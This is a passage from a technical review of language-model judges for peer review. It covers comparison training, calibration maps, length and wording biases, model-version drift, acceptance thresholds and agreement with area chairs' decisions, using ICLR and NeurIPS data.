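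Zheng and colleagues ranked the test papers by fitting a Bradley-Terry model and accepted the top 31.4%, the average acceptance rate for ICLR 2023 and 2024. The table shows results for 634 ICLR 2025 papers, of which the conference accepted about 31%. The shares accepted by DeepReview, CycleReviewer and SEA-E, three systems trained on reviews, are calculated from their accuracy and kappa.

| System | Share accepted | Kappa | AUC | Rank correlation |
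|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues' trained model | 31% | 0.346 | 0.741 | 0.409 |
| The same model before training | 31% | 0.053 | 0.523 | 0.084 |
| DeepReview-14B | 29% | 0.251 | 0.662 | 0.401 |
| DeepReview-7B | 21% | 0.094 | 0.592 | 0.297 |
| CycleReviewer-8B | 17% | 0.093 | 0.653 | 0.278 |
| SEA-E | 93% | 0.051 | 0.564 | 0.140 |
| Zhang and colleagues' method, with GPT-oss-120B | 31% | 0.170 | 0.613 | 0.264 |

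Training on comparisons greatly improved the ranking of the papers, which mapping the scores could not have done. Both stages of training contributed. Kappa was 0.192 with only the first stage and 0.148 with only the second.

The comparison model's advantage over DeepReview-14B is less certain. With 634 papers, each kappa is uncertain by about ±0.08, so the gap of 0.095 could be partly due to chance. A poor cut-off can't explain that gap, since DeepReview-14B accepted nearly the same share of papers as the conference did. The rank correlations are almost equal, but the difference in AUC is stronger evidence that the comparison model is better at separating accepted papers from rejected ones.

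The comparison model also did this with half as many parameters and without the full text, but it needed about 10,000 comparisons, or 16 per paper.

Training a model on reviews doesn't guarantee that its scores will be at a suitable level. SEA-E accepted 93% of the papers, while CycleReviewer-8B accepted only 17%. Both would still need a mapping from their scores to human reviewers' scores, or a new cut-off for acceptance.

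### Other conferences and years

Zheng and colleagues tested only on papers newer than their training papers, so their ICLR 2025 results show some transfer to a later year. They also ranked 500 papers from each of five other 2025 conferences. Accepted papers ranked 18.5 percentile points higher than rejected ones at ICML and 15.9 points higher at NeurIPS. If these are differences between averages, they correspond to AUCs of about 0.69 and 0.66, somewhat below the 0.74 at ICLR.

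The other three conferences, ACL, EMNLP and NAACL, specialize in language processing. For these, the researchers compared papers from the main program with papers in Findings, a second tier of accepted work. The gaps were only 5.2 to 11.4 points, which is unsurprising because all the papers had been accepted.

Żurawicki and colleagues found that rejected papers make up only 5% of the NeurIPS papers with public reviews. These rejections may not be typical, which further weakens the NeurIPS result. The comparison with DeepReview used only ICLR papers, so it doesn't show whether training on comparisons transfers better than training on scores.

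*GraphReview* (2026) tested two more ranking systems, its own and NAIPv2-8B, on 500 papers each from ICLR 2026 and ICML 2025. GraphReview's system uses a graph to gather extra evidence about each paper. It ranked the median paper accepted as a poster 43 percentile points above the median rejected paper at ICLR and 39 points above at ICML. For NAIPv2-8B, the gaps were about 21 points at ICLR and 27 at ICML. How well a ranking transfers therefore depends heavily on the system.

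Easy test pairs can also make transfer look better than it is. The models that Tong and colleagues trained on citation counts did well on pairs of ICLR submissions from 2017 to 2026, but those pairs came from the top and bottom 10% of each year's ratings. The median gap within a pair was 6.1 points, so the test gives little evidence of how well the models judge papers near the acceptance line.

Even a ranking that transfers well needs a new cut-off at each conference. Zheng and colleagues' cut-off of 31.4% suited their ICLR 2025 test set, but another conference may accept a different share of papers. Models that give scores also have to adapt when the scale changes. A model trained on ICLR ratings from 2023 to 2025 would have learned to give 5s, which the 2026 scale doesn't include.

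## Which errors remain after calibration

A model's scores can match the mean and spread of the reviewers' scores and still favor the wrong papers. Suppose the model's score for paper *i* is

$$m_i = a + c\,q_i + \lambda \ln L_i + e_i$$

where *q*<sub>i</sub> is the paper's merit, *L*<sub>i</sub> its length in tokens, *e*<sub>i</sub> random noise and λ the effect of length itself. Take two papers with the same merit and the same noise, one twice as long as the other. If λ is positive, the model scores the longer one 0.69λ points higher. A strictly monotone map *g* always gives the higher model score the higher converted score, so

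$$m_{\text{long}} > m_{\text{short}} \;\Rightarrow\; g(m_{\text{long}}) > g(m_{\text{short}})$$

and the longer paper still ranks first. With λ = 0.5 the gap is 0.35 points. A constant shift leaves it at 0.35, while matching mean and spread, which multiplied every difference by 2.67 in the earlier invented example, widens it to 0.93. Isotonic regression and quantile matching can merge the two papers into a tie, but they can't put the shorter one ahead.

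In practice the noise differs between papers. If its standard deviation is 0.5 points, the longer paper scores higher 69% of the time instead of 50%, and applying a strictly increasing map to the scores doesn't change that percentage.

A small length effect matters more when scores are compressed, because each point of merit then raises the score by only *c* points. If doubling a paper's length adds 0.1 points to its score and *c* is 0.3, the extra length raises the score as much as a third of a point of merit would.

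Suppose half the papers in a pool are long and half are short, the two halves are equally good, and the judge scores each long paper as if its merit were 0.35 points higher. If merit follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.16 and the judge makes no other errors, the top 30% of papers by score will include 35% of the long papers and 25% of the short ones. Comparing the overall distribution of the judge's scores with the reviewers' would not reveal this bias.

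### Agreement across a pool and within groups

A correlation over a whole pool of papers depends on both how well a judge separates groups and how well it ranks papers within each group. Suppose ratings average 6 in one research area and 4 in another of the same size, with a standard deviation of 1 in each. A judge that gave every paper its area's average would have a correlation of 0.71 with the ratings, but it couldn't rank any two papers from the same area.

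Real areas differ less. Xu and colleagues found mean ratings of 5.11 in the 20 ICLR topics with the highest acceptance rates and 4.49 in the 20 with the lowest. If a pool were split equally between those two groups and its ratings were as spread out as ICLR 2025's, scoring papers only by their group would give a correlation of about 0.27 with reviewers' ratings. The figure for a whole conference would be lower, because these topics are extremes. Still, GPT-4o-mini's direct scores reached a correlation of only 0.204 on all of ICLR 2025, so it would be worth measuring how much of that correlation remains within areas.

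Calibration can also raise agreement across a pool without improving the order within any group. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026) had a language model compare documents found for the same search query, then fitted Bradley-Terry values to the comparisons. The model also answered five yes-or-no questions about each document, such as whether it directly answered the query. The researchers used these answers to estimate an offset and a positive scale factor for each query.

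The rank correlation with human grades, pooled over all queries, rose from 0.64–0.69 to 0.75–0.83, depending on the set of queries, but the order of documents within each query didn't change. An offset for each research area could similarly raise the pooled correlation for papers, but it wouldn't help an area chair choose between two papers on the same topic.

### Checking and correcting by group

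A researcher can check a map for length bias by comparing the human ratings of short and long papers that have similar converted scores and weren't used in the fit. If papers with a converted score of 6 have a mean rating of 6.3 when short and 5.7 when long, the map overrates long papers. The same check works for research areas, although it needs more data. With typical errors of about 1.1 points, 100 papers determine an area's average error to within about 0.22 points, so checking ICLR's 21 areas this precisely would take about 2,100 papers. Even with a perfect map, about one of the 21 would probably fall outside its 95% interval by chance.

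Position is easier to correct, because when papers are placed at random, subtracting the differences between places removes no information about merit.

Length may carry such information. The simplest map that includes length is

$$g(m,L) = b_0 + b_1 m + b_2 \ln L$$

fitted by regression to human ratings. Unlike a map of *m* alone, it can reverse the order of two papers. Suppose merit rises by δ for each unit of log length, and noise in the human ratings is unrelated to length. Then

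$$b_2 = \delta(1-b_1c) - b_1\lambda$$

The first term adds points for merit in long papers that the model's score doesn't reflect, and the second subtracts the model's bonus for length. With *b*<sub>1</sub> = 0.5, *c* = 1 and λ = 0.2, *b*<sub>2</sub> is −0.1 if length is unrelated to merit, 0 if δ is 0.2, and +0.1 if δ is 0.4. The two errors can cancel, so a map can pass the check by length even though the judge rewards padding. The map may even need to add points for length. Measuring λ still requires a padding experiment.

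Removing all correlation between score and length is riskier, because length may itself be correlated with merit. Suppose a model's scores have a correlation of 0.4 with merit and 0.5 with log length. If log length is uncorrelated with merit, the correction raises the scores' correlation with merit to 0.46. If log length has a correlation of 0.3 with merit, the correction lowers the scores' correlation with merit to 0.29. The correction helps only when the correlation between log length and merit is below about 0.11.

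The link between length and score can also differ by field. Kousha and Thelwall (2026), in *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?*, compared abstract length with ChatGPT scores for 99,277 British journal articles. The scores were averaged over three models that read only titles and abstracts. Longer abstracts got significantly higher scores in 22 of 34 fields and significantly lower ones in 7. The correlation was 0.218 in history and −0.311 in clinical medicine, where journals often impose a fixed structure and strict word limits. Experts' scores had a significant positive correlation with length in only 3 fields and a negative one in 12, though the expert scores were departmental averages, which probably weakens the correlations. Applying the same length correction to every field could easily move scores in the wrong direction in some of them.

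### Rewritten papers of similar length

A calibration map that includes length does not correct for wording. Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues tested the effect of wording in *Style over Substance?*, published in October 2026. They took 504 ICLR 2026 papers, 12 accepted and 12 rejected from each of 21 research areas, and had Claude Opus 5 rewrite them in a more confident and a more cautious style. They told it to keep all claims, results, numbers, citations and technical terms, and to keep the length about the same.

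The confident versions had 0.8 hedges, such as "may" or "suggests", per 1,000 words, the originals had 1.5, and the cautious versions had 13.6, so the cautious versions were much further from normal writing. Six model judges then scored each version separately on a scale of 1 to 10, and scores above 4.5 counted as acceptance. The last two columns give the figure for the confident version first, then the cautious one.

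| Judge | Original | Confident | Cautious | Papers where this version scored higher | Papers accepted only in this version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 3.55 | 3.62 | 3.48 | 20% / 8% | 5.6% / 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.68 | 4.58 | 4.17 | 40% / 6% | 21.0% / 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 5.29 | 4.74 | 4.52 | 36% / 27% | 15.1% / 10.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 7.12 | 7.24 | 6.73 | 52% / 9% | 0.2% / 0.0% |
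| Qwen3 VL 235B | 8.02 | 8.02 | 7.71 | 36% / 10% | 0.2% / 0.0% |
| GLM 4.7 | 6.28 | 6.12 | 5.34 | 55% / 19% | 19.6% / 7.9% |

Every judge gave the confident versions higher scores on average, by 0.14 to 0.78 points. Some decisions changed only because of noise. Gemini's scores for the same text varied with a standard deviation of 1.24 points, so many of its decisions would change in both directions even if wording had no effect. The difference between the shares of decisions that changed in each direction is more informative, and it was largest for Claude, at 18 percentage points. Gemma and Qwen3 VL changed few decisions because they scored almost every paper far above the cut-off of 4.5. Calibrating their scores would put the cut-off where more papers are, so wording would change more decisions.

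The judges penalized caution more consistently than they rewarded confidence. All six scored the cautious versions below the originals, but only GPT-5.5 and Gemma scored the confident versions significantly above them. Claude and Gemini scored the originals above both rewrites. The rewrites also omitted references to appendices, as instructed, which may have made the evidence look weaker.

In a further test, adding hedges to the confident versions lowered the scores from GPT-5.5, Claude and Gemini. Removing words such as "clearly" significantly changed only Claude's scores.

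Length probably doesn't explain why the cautious versions got lower scores. The researchers report no word counts, but the extra hedges would, if anything, have made these versions slightly longer. Changes in content are harder to rule out. An automatic measure of factual consistency with the original (maximum 1) was 0.965 for the confident versions and 0.895 for the cautious ones. The cautious versions' figure rose to 0.935 when the researchers ignored hedges and words of emphasis, so the wording itself caused part of the gap.

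The researchers also had Claude Opus 5 rewrite the papers in styles typical of native and non-native English speakers. This made no significant difference to any judge's overall scores. The method could detect a preference for one style over the other, because GPT-5.5, Claude and Gemini showed one when the prompt told them to give weight to linguistic style.

Of the three judges compared with human ratings, Claude Sonnet 4.6 came closest. After Platt scaling, it also had the most accurate acceptance probabilities, with an average squared error of 0.215, compared with 0.250 for giving every paper a 50% chance. Yet it preferred the confident version nearly seven times as often as the cautious one. Platt scaling with a positive fitted slope keeps scores in the same order, so it can't reverse any of those preferences. Baumann and colleagues also found that stylistic rewriting raised AI reviewers'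 scores.

### When a fitted map goes out of date

A calibration map describes one model, prompt, rating scale and pool of papers, and a change in any of them can make the map wrong. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had the old and new versions of three open-weight models score the same short proposals, derived from machine learning submissions, with the same instructions.

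| Change of version | Shift in mean score, in standard deviations | Share of the top 30% replaced | Tied pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 higher | 37% | 18% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 lower (uncertain) | 39% | 26% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 higher | 59% | 86% |

The Mistral update left little of the old top 30% in place; choosing a new top 30% at random would replace 70% of it. Some proposals would also be replaced if the same version scored them all twice. The new version gave 93% of proposals the same score, although its written comments differed from one proposal to the next. A single monotone map could correct the mean, but it removed less than 8% of the differences between versions on individual proposals.

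Zhang and Yang recommend about 200 test calls before switching versions. If only the overall level of the scores has moved, a new calibration map is enough. If the papers' order has changed, they need new scores, and if most scores have become identical, the new version shouldn't be used. The test papers have to resemble the real pool. Gemma's new version looked 0.30 standard deviations stricter on a constructed test set, but only 0.11 stricter on the wider pool.

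A new prompt can require a new calibration map even if the model stays the same. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning raised the standard deviation of the new Mistral version's scores from 0.31 to 0.53, but made no difference to the old version. Changing the input can also require a new map, as when adding figures raised Qwen2.5-VL's scores in Alharbi's test.

*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) advises rerunning a fixed test set whenever the provider, model version or settings change, and at regular intervals during long projects. *Who Drifted* (2026) explains that because the test papers stay the same, a change in their scores means the judge has changed, whereas a change in only the scores of new submissions means the submissions have changed.

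Neither result shows whether the reviewers' standards have changed, because the test papers keep their old human ratings. *PromptOps* (2026) points out that a judge's agreement with people can fall even if the judge stays the same. Xu and colleagues report that ICLR's acceptance rate for graph and geometry learning went from 4.9 percentage points above the conference average in 2024 to 5.9 points below it in 2026. A correction for that area based on 2024 decisions could therefore have adjusted scores in the wrong direction two years later. Detecting such changes requires new human ratings or decisions each year.

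When the rating scale changes, researchers should convert individual ratings before averaging them, because two papers with the same mean on the old scale can have different means on the new one. For example, ratings of 5, 5 and 5 on the 2025 scale have the same mean as 3, 6 and 6. If 2 replaces 3 and 4 replaces 5, as on the 2026 scale, the means become 4 and 4.67.

None of the studies discussed here fits a full map at one conference and tests it at another, but the averages in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* allow a rough test of a constant shift. Subtracting the inflation measured on ICLR 2023 from ICLR 2025 scores would leave Llama 3.3-70B's scores 0.31 points too high and GPT-5.4's 0.09 points too low. Those errors are much smaller than Llama's 0.93-point difference between ICLR 2023 and NeurIPS 2022, though the mix of accepted and rejected papers affects all the figures.

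Applying calibration to AI-written papers is a larger extrapolation, because the available maps were fitted to conference submissions. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) found that reusing one calibration for the output of different models can distort estimates of each model's accuracy, and can distort comparisons between models even more. A map fitted to ICLR papers could likewise favor one AI system over another if their writing styles differ. Checking this would require human ratings for a sample of papers from each system.

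## Choosing the threshold for acceptance

Turning scores into decisions requires a threshold, and every paper that scores at or above it is accepted. At ICLR the obvious choice is 6, the lowest rating a reviewer can give in favor of acceptance. That threshold works for a model judge only if a 6 from the model means roughly the same as a 6 from a reviewer.

When GPT-4o-mini scored the ICLR 2025 submissions directly, it gave less than 7 to under 2% of them, so a cut-off of 6 accepts nearly everything. When Huang and Zhou raised the cut-off from 5 to 7, the error rates hardly changed.

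A cut-off of 6 can also be too strict. GPT-5.4 scored the ICLR 2025 papers in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* about half a point lower than the reviewers did. In Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez's ICLR 2026 sample, papers accepted as posters had a median human rating of 5.33, so a cut-off of 6 would have rejected at least half of them even when applied to the reviewers' own scores.

*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (Georgantas, 2026) found a similar problem with a newer model. GPT-5.4 scored 100 ICLR 2026 papers from 0 to 100, once through AIPR, a commercial reviewing system that Georgantas founded, and once with a one-paragraph prompt. AIPR's AUC was 0.87 and the short prompt's was 0.80, a difference that could be due to chance. But at a cut-off of 60, fixed in advance, AIPR accepted almost every paper and had a balanced accuracy of 51%, compared with 72% for the short prompt. The conference had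 rejected all 15 papers in AIPR's lowest-scoring group, whose scores went up to 70. AIPR could identify weak papers, but 60 was too low a cut-off for its scores.

### Matching the base rate

*Base-rate matching* sets the cut-off so that the model rejects the same share of papers as the human standard does. Huang and Zhou tested this on the 8,655 ICLR 2025 submissions that authors did not withdraw. Their standard was a mean reviewer rating of 6, and 59.5% of the papers (about 5,150) fell below it. For each method, they chose the model-score cut-off that brought the rejection rate closest to 59.5%.

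GPT-4o-mini's direct score for each paper was the average of three runs, so many papers tied. As a result, the closest available cut-off was 7.67, which rejected 62.4% of papers. In the table, the shares of good papers rejected at matched cut-offs are calculated from the other figures.

| Method and cut-off | Papers below 6 rejected | Papers at 6 or above rejected | Accuracy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
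| Direct scoring, 6 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 40.8% | 0.004 |
| Direct scoring, matched | 66.9% | 56% | 57.7% | 0.112 |
| Elo, 6 | 61.4% | 53.8% | 55.3% | 0.076 |
| Elo, matched | 62.7% | 55% | 55.6% | 0.079 |
| Swiss tournament, 6 | 80.6% | 74.9% | 58.1% | 0.061 |
| Swiss tournament, matched | 62.8% | 55% | 55.6% | 0.078 |
| Reject every paper | 100% | 100% | 59.5% | 0 |

Direct scoring caught about 26 of the 5,150 papers below the line at a cut-off of 6, and about 3,450 at 7.67. Rejecting 62.4% of all papers at random would have caught 62.4% of those below the line, only 4.5 percentage points fewer than the 7.67 cut-off did. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, so it rose only to 0.112.

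Raising the cut-off from 6 to 7.67 has the same effect as subtracting 1.67 from every score and keeping the cut-off at 6. Neither changes the order of the papers, so kappa rises from 0.004 to 0.112 only because the cut-off is better placed relative to the scores. Kappa is still low because the scores rank the papers poorly.

Matching the cut-offs made little difference to Elo because a cut-off of 6 already rejected about 58% of papers, partly because Elo's ratings had been rescaled. With matched cut-offs, direct scoring had a kappa 0.032 higher than Elo's (95% interval 0.006 to 0.058) and used 3 model calls per paper instead of 12.5. Elo's lead at the fixed cut-off therefore came from where its scores fell relative to the cut-off, not from ranking the papers better.

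Tied scores limit how well matching works. The matched cut-off for the Swiss tournament fell among 1,819 papers with identical scores, so which of them were accepted depended on the sorting method. Of these papers, 1,123 were below the reviewers' cut-off and 696 were above it. Ties were also common with the critical-reviewer prompt that Zhu and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini, where 73% of papers got a 6. A cut-off of 6 accepts 80% of the papers, while a cut-off of 8 accepts 7%. No cut-off accepts a share between those two.

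Matching the cut-off also can't help a model that ranks papers badly. On the sample of 232 papers, direct scoring by GPT-4o-mini reached a kappa of 0.336 with a matched cut-off. The best kappa from any of the five methods was 0.160 with GPT-oss-120B and 0.101 with Llama 3.3-70B.

### Averaging repeated scores

Huang and Zhou also tested whether scoring each paper several times would make the fixed cut-off work. They ran direct scoring five times on the small sample and averaged the scores for the 230 papers that received a score in all five runs.

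| Measure | 1 run | 2 runs | 3 runs | 4 runs | 5 runs | Elo, at the cost of 5 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation | 0.396 | 0.460 | 0.460 | 0.446 | 0.482 | 0.410 |
| Kappa at 6 | 0.046 | 0.046 | 0.046 | 0.052 | 0.046 | 0.267 |
| Kappa, matched cut-off | 0.288 | 0.349 | 0.322 | 0.251 | 0.296 | 0.225 |

Averaging the model's scores across runs improved the ranking but did not change kappa at the fixed cut-off, because it reduces random noise but not the inflation present in every run. If reviewers rated a paper 4 and the model gives it 7, 7, 8, 7 and 7, the average is 7.2, and a cut-off of 6 still accepts it.

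Kappa at the matched cut-off does not rise steadily either. With 230 papers, each value is uncertain by about ±0.13, so the test is too small to show whether the better ranking also leads to better decisions.

### How the spread of papers affects kappa

At the fixed cut-off, Elo's kappa was 0.267 on the 232 papers and 0.076 on the full pool, although nearly the same share of papers was above the cut-off in both. Huang and Zhou say kappa fell because reviewers' ratings varied less in the full pool (a standard deviation of 1.16, compared with 2.16 for the 232 papers), which left fewer easy papers far from the cut-off.

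A simple model gives an idea of the size of this effect. Suppose that the judge sees each paper's rating with a random error whose standard deviation is *s*. If σ is the standard deviation of the ratings, the correlation between the judge's scores and the ratings is

$$r = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+s^2}}$$

An error of 4.9 points gives a correlation of 0.40 on the small sample, close to Elo's. The same error gives only 0.23 on the full pool. If both sets of scores follow bell curves and both cut-offs are in the middle, the judge and the reviewers agree on a share ½ + arcsin(*r*)/π of the papers. Half of the papers would agree by chance, so

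$$\kappa = \frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin r$$

This gives a kappa of 0.26 for the small sample and 0.15 for the full pool, and setting the threshold so that 40% of papers are above it hardly changes either figure. The narrower spread therefore explains more than half of the fall, but not all of it. Elo's rank correlation on the full pool was 0.142, well below the predicted 0.23. Chance in which papers the judge compared may have contributed, since the full-pool ratings from 15 comparisons per paper correlated at only 0.81 with those from 25.

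For ICLR 2025, reviewer noise limits a judge's correlation to 0.81. By the same formula, a judge at that limit would have a kappa of about 0.6, the highest possible.

Other samples may also be easier to classify than a real pool of submissions. Georgantas drew the 100 papers from a set in which a third of the accepted papers were orals (papers chosen for a talk), compared with about 4% at ICLR 2026. AIPR's AUC of 0.87 would therefore probably be lower on a typical pool.

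### Why rejecting every paper was more accurate

In the full-pool test, every method was less accurate than rejecting all the papers, which gives 59.5% accuracy. Direct scoring with its matched cut-off was 57.7% accurate. It accepted about 3,250 papers, but only 48% of them were above the reviewers' line, so rejecting those papers too would have raised its accuracy.

More generally, if a share *q* of papers is below the line and the model also rejects a share *q*, it beats rejecting everything only if

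$$\kappa > 1-\frac{1}{2q}$$

When 59.5% of papers are below the line (*q* = 0.595), kappa has to be above 0.16 to beat rejecting everything. A single human reviewer's kappa of 0.341 is well above that, while direct scoring's is only 0.112. Direct scoring does narrowly beat rejecting everything when the recorded decisions are the standard. The required kappa rises as a conference becomes more selective, and has to be above 0.31 if 73% of papers are below the line.

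Accuracy weights every error equally, which rarely suits a conference. Rejecting every paper is 59.5% accurate but leaves the conference with no papers to present.

### Cut-offs based on probabilities and costs

Another option is to convert each score to a probability of acceptance, for example by Platt scaling, and accept papers with a probability of at least 50%. If the probabilities are well calibrated, no other cut-off has a higher expected accuracy. But this rule may accept far fewer papers than the conference wants. With bell-shaped scores and a correlation of 0.20, which is about the correlation for direct scoring on the full pool, only the top 12% of papers would have more than a 50% chance of being above the line. Accepting only those papers would be about one percentage point more accurate than rejecting every paper.

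If one error is worse than the other, the cut-off should reflect that. Let *p* be the probability that a paper deserves acceptance, *C*<sub>A</sub> the cost of accepting a weak paper and *C*<sub>R</sub> the cost of rejecting a good one. Accepting the paper has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*<sub>A</sub>, and rejecting it has an expected cost of *pC*<sub>R</sub>. Accepting is cheaper when

$$p > \frac{C_A}{C_A+C_R}$$

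If rejecting a good paper and accepting a weak one are equally bad, the cut-off for acceptance is a 50% probability that the paper is good. If rejecting a good paper is three times as bad, the cut-off falls to 25%, and if accepting a weak one is three times as bad, it rises to 75%. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) sets out the theory behind such rules and shows how to avoid error costs that make no economic sense.

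The table applies this to the 1,000 invented papers used earlier to compare calibration maps. Reviewers gave 6 or higher to 20 of the 100 papers that the model scored 6, 170 of the 500 it scored 7, and 260 of the 400 it scored 8, so the probabilities are 20%, 34% and 65%. The less serious error has a weight of 1 and the more serious one has a weight of 3.

| Rule | Weak papers accepted | Good papers rejected | Equal costs | Rejecting a good paper costs 3 | Accepting a weak paper costs 3 |
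|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every paper | 550 | 0 | 550 | 550 | 1,650 |
| Accept 7s and 8s | 470 | 20 | 490 | **530** | 1,430 |
| Accept 8s only | 140 | 190 | **330** | 710 | 610 |
| Reject every paper | 0 | 450 | 450 | 1,350 | **450** |

The lowest total in each cost column is in bold. In the last column, rejecting every paper gives the lowest total, because none of the model's scores implies at least a 75% chance that the paper is good.

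The formula needs well-calibrated probabilities. Without them, a researcher can try every cut-off on papers with known outcomes and keep the one whose errors do the least total harm. scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, includes a tool for this. Its worked example, on lending, sets the cost of treating a bad credit risk as good at five times the cost of treating a good one as bad.

The harm done by wrong scores depends on what happens to papers below the cut-off. Georgantas proposes using low scores only to flag papers for a closer look by a person. A good paper with a low score then gets one extra reading, while a weak paper with a high score may go unnoticed, so the cut-off can be fairly high. Automatic rejection would do much more harm to good papers. At a cut-off of 6, the Swiss tournament rejected 81% of the papers below the line, but also 2,626 papers above it. Huang and Zhou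 consider this defensible only if people review every paper it rejects.

### Estimating the acceptance rate in advance

Huang and Zhou could match the base rate because they already had the reviewers' ratings. A conference using a model during reviewing would have to estimate its acceptance rate, and the previous year's rate can be misleading. According to a fact sheet from ICLR (2026), the conference accepted 32% of submissions in 2025 and 27% in 2026. At the 2025 rate, it would have accepted about 880 more papers in 2026 than it did. For 2027, ICLR has limited authors to 20 submissions each, and new authors to one, which could change the number and quality of submissions.

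Withdrawals add to the uncertainty. Huang and Zhou left out withdrawn papers, but nobody knows at the submission deadline which papers will be withdrawn. If the conference applied an acceptance rate calculated from decided papers to all submissions, it would accept too many.

An error of a few percentage points in the estimated rate probably matters less than the quality of the ranking. At a cut-off of 6, the Swiss tournament rejected 78% of papers, far more than the 59.5% below the line, yet its kappa was only 0.017 lower than with a matched cut-off. The error would still matter to people whose papers are near the cut-off.

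Epstein and colleagues propose using the model's ranking to assign extra human reviewers, rather than to decide acceptance with a cut-off. The extra reviewers would go to papers near the expected acceptance line, where another review is most likely to change the outcome. Area chairs would not see the ranking, and some randomly chosen papers would also get extra reviews, so that an additional reviewer wouldn't reveal that a paper was borderline. They estimate a cost of about $75 for each decision improved.

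## Agreement with area chairs' decisions

Most of the comparisons so far use reviewers' ratings as the standard, but a conference acts on its area chairs' recommendations. Several studies therefore compare model judges with the recorded decisions to accept or reject.

### What a recorded decision contains

Area chairs weigh the authors' reply and the discussion as well as the reviews, so their decisions draw on more information than a model judge usually gets. A model given only the manuscript has no record, for example, of a reviewer dropping an objection after the authors ran another experiment. This probably matters for a minority of papers. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) cites Kargaran and colleagues' finding that 75% to 81% of reviews don't change after the authors reply.

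Conferences also have limited room, especially for talks. ICLR 2026 chose only 224 of its accepted papers for talks. Whether a borderline paper gets in, or a good paper gets a talk, can depend on the other submissions that year. A model that scores one paper at a time has no information about those submissions.

### Two human reference points

*When Should Humans Step In?* (Tan, Sagan and colleagues, 2026) measured how well reviewers' mean ratings predict decisions on 3,408 papers from ICLR 2019 and 2021, and found an AUC of about 0.955. In 2019, the conference accepted all 43 papers with a mean rating of 7.5 or more and rejected 204 of the 205 with a mean of 4 or less.

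Tan and colleagues treat 0.955 as the effective ceiling for predicting decisions. This figure measures how closely area chairs follow their reviewers, whose ratings they read before deciding, so it isn't a fair human baseline for a model. It is also based on several reviewers' ratings, which they could revise after the authors replied, and an expert working alone would do much worse.

An experiment at NeurIPS 2021 gives a more independent comparison. The organizers sent about 10% of submissions to two separate committees. One committee accepted 48% of the papers the other accepted, and rejected 83% of the papers the other rejected. Averaging the two percentages gives a balanced accuracy of about 66%.

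This baseline isn't directly comparable either, because the papers came from a different conference with a lower acceptance rate than the ICLR samples below, and each committee could draw on several reviewers, the authors' replies and a discussion.

A model with a balanced accuracy of 66% agrees with a committee about as well as another committee would, but a better judge could exceed 66%, because both committees' judgments were noisy. If the committees' underlying assessments followed bell curves, the published rates imply a correlation of about 0.47 between them. A judge with no noise of its own would then have a correlation of √0.47, or about 0.69, with one committee and, if it accepted the same share of papers, a balanced accuracy of about 73%.

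### The AI Scientist's Automated Reviewer

The Automated Reviewer was built to quickly grade papers written by the AI Scientist, a program that writes machine learning papers. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests it on ordinary ICLR submissions. It uses o4-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025, to write five independent reviews of a paper following the NeurIPS guidelines, each with scores and a preliminary verdict. The model then takes the role of an area chair, reads all five reviews and decides whether to accept the paper.

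Lu and colleagues tested it on 1,000 papers from 2017 to 2024, whose decisions o4-mini could have seen in training, and on papers from 2025, which the model could not have seen.

| Measure | NeurIPS 2021 committees | Automated Reviewer, 2017–2024 | Automated Reviewer, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66% | 69% | 66% |
| Accuracy | 73% | 65% | 63% |
| Accuracy of rejecting every paper | – | 65% | 56% |
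| Good papers rejected | 52% | 17% | 17% |
| Weak papers accepted | 17% | 45% | 52% |
| F1 | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.67 |

"Good" and "weak" here refer only to the recorded decision, or to the other committee's decision in the NeurIPS column.

The drop from 69% to 66% could mean that the model remembered some of the older decisions, but each figure has a margin of error of 3 or 4 percentage points. The human figure is also uncertain, by about 5 points if it was calculated from the 412 papers that Lu and colleagues used in their significance tests. They found no significant difference between the Automated Reviewer and the committees in those tests, but the real difference could still be several points in either direction.

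The similar balanced accuracies come from different errors. A NeurIPS committee rejected about half of the papers that the other committee accepted. The Automated Reviewer rejected only 17% of accepted papers but accepted about half of the rejected ones. The published rates imply that it accepted 58% of the older papers and 66% of the newer ones, whereas the conference accepted 35% and 44%. On the older papers, it was no more accurate than rejecting every paper would have been.

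Cohen's kappa, also calculated from the published rates, is about 0.32 for the committees, 0.33 for the Automated Reviewer on the older papers and 0.30 on the newer ones. The model is close to the committees on this measure, as it is on balanced accuracy.

### Why the F1 comparison favors the model

Lu and colleagues also report that the Automated Reviewer beat the human committees on F1. This measure combines two shares: how many of the papers that the judge accepted were good, and how many of the good papers the judge accepted. With *TP* for good papers accepted, *FP* for weak papers accepted and *FN* for good papers rejected, it is

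$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

The F1 formula doesn't count correctly rejected papers, so a judge gets credit for recognizing weak work only by avoiding false acceptances. F1 also rises with the share of good papers in the sample, even if the judge's error rates stay the same. The table below applies the published error rates to acceptance rates of about 27%, which the NeurIPS figures imply, and 35% and 44%, from the two ICLR samples.

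| Judge | F1 at 27% accepted | F1 at 35% accepted | F1 at 44% accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every paper | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| NeurIPS committee | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Automated Reviewer, 2017–2024 error rates | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Automated Reviewer, 2025 error rates | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.67 |

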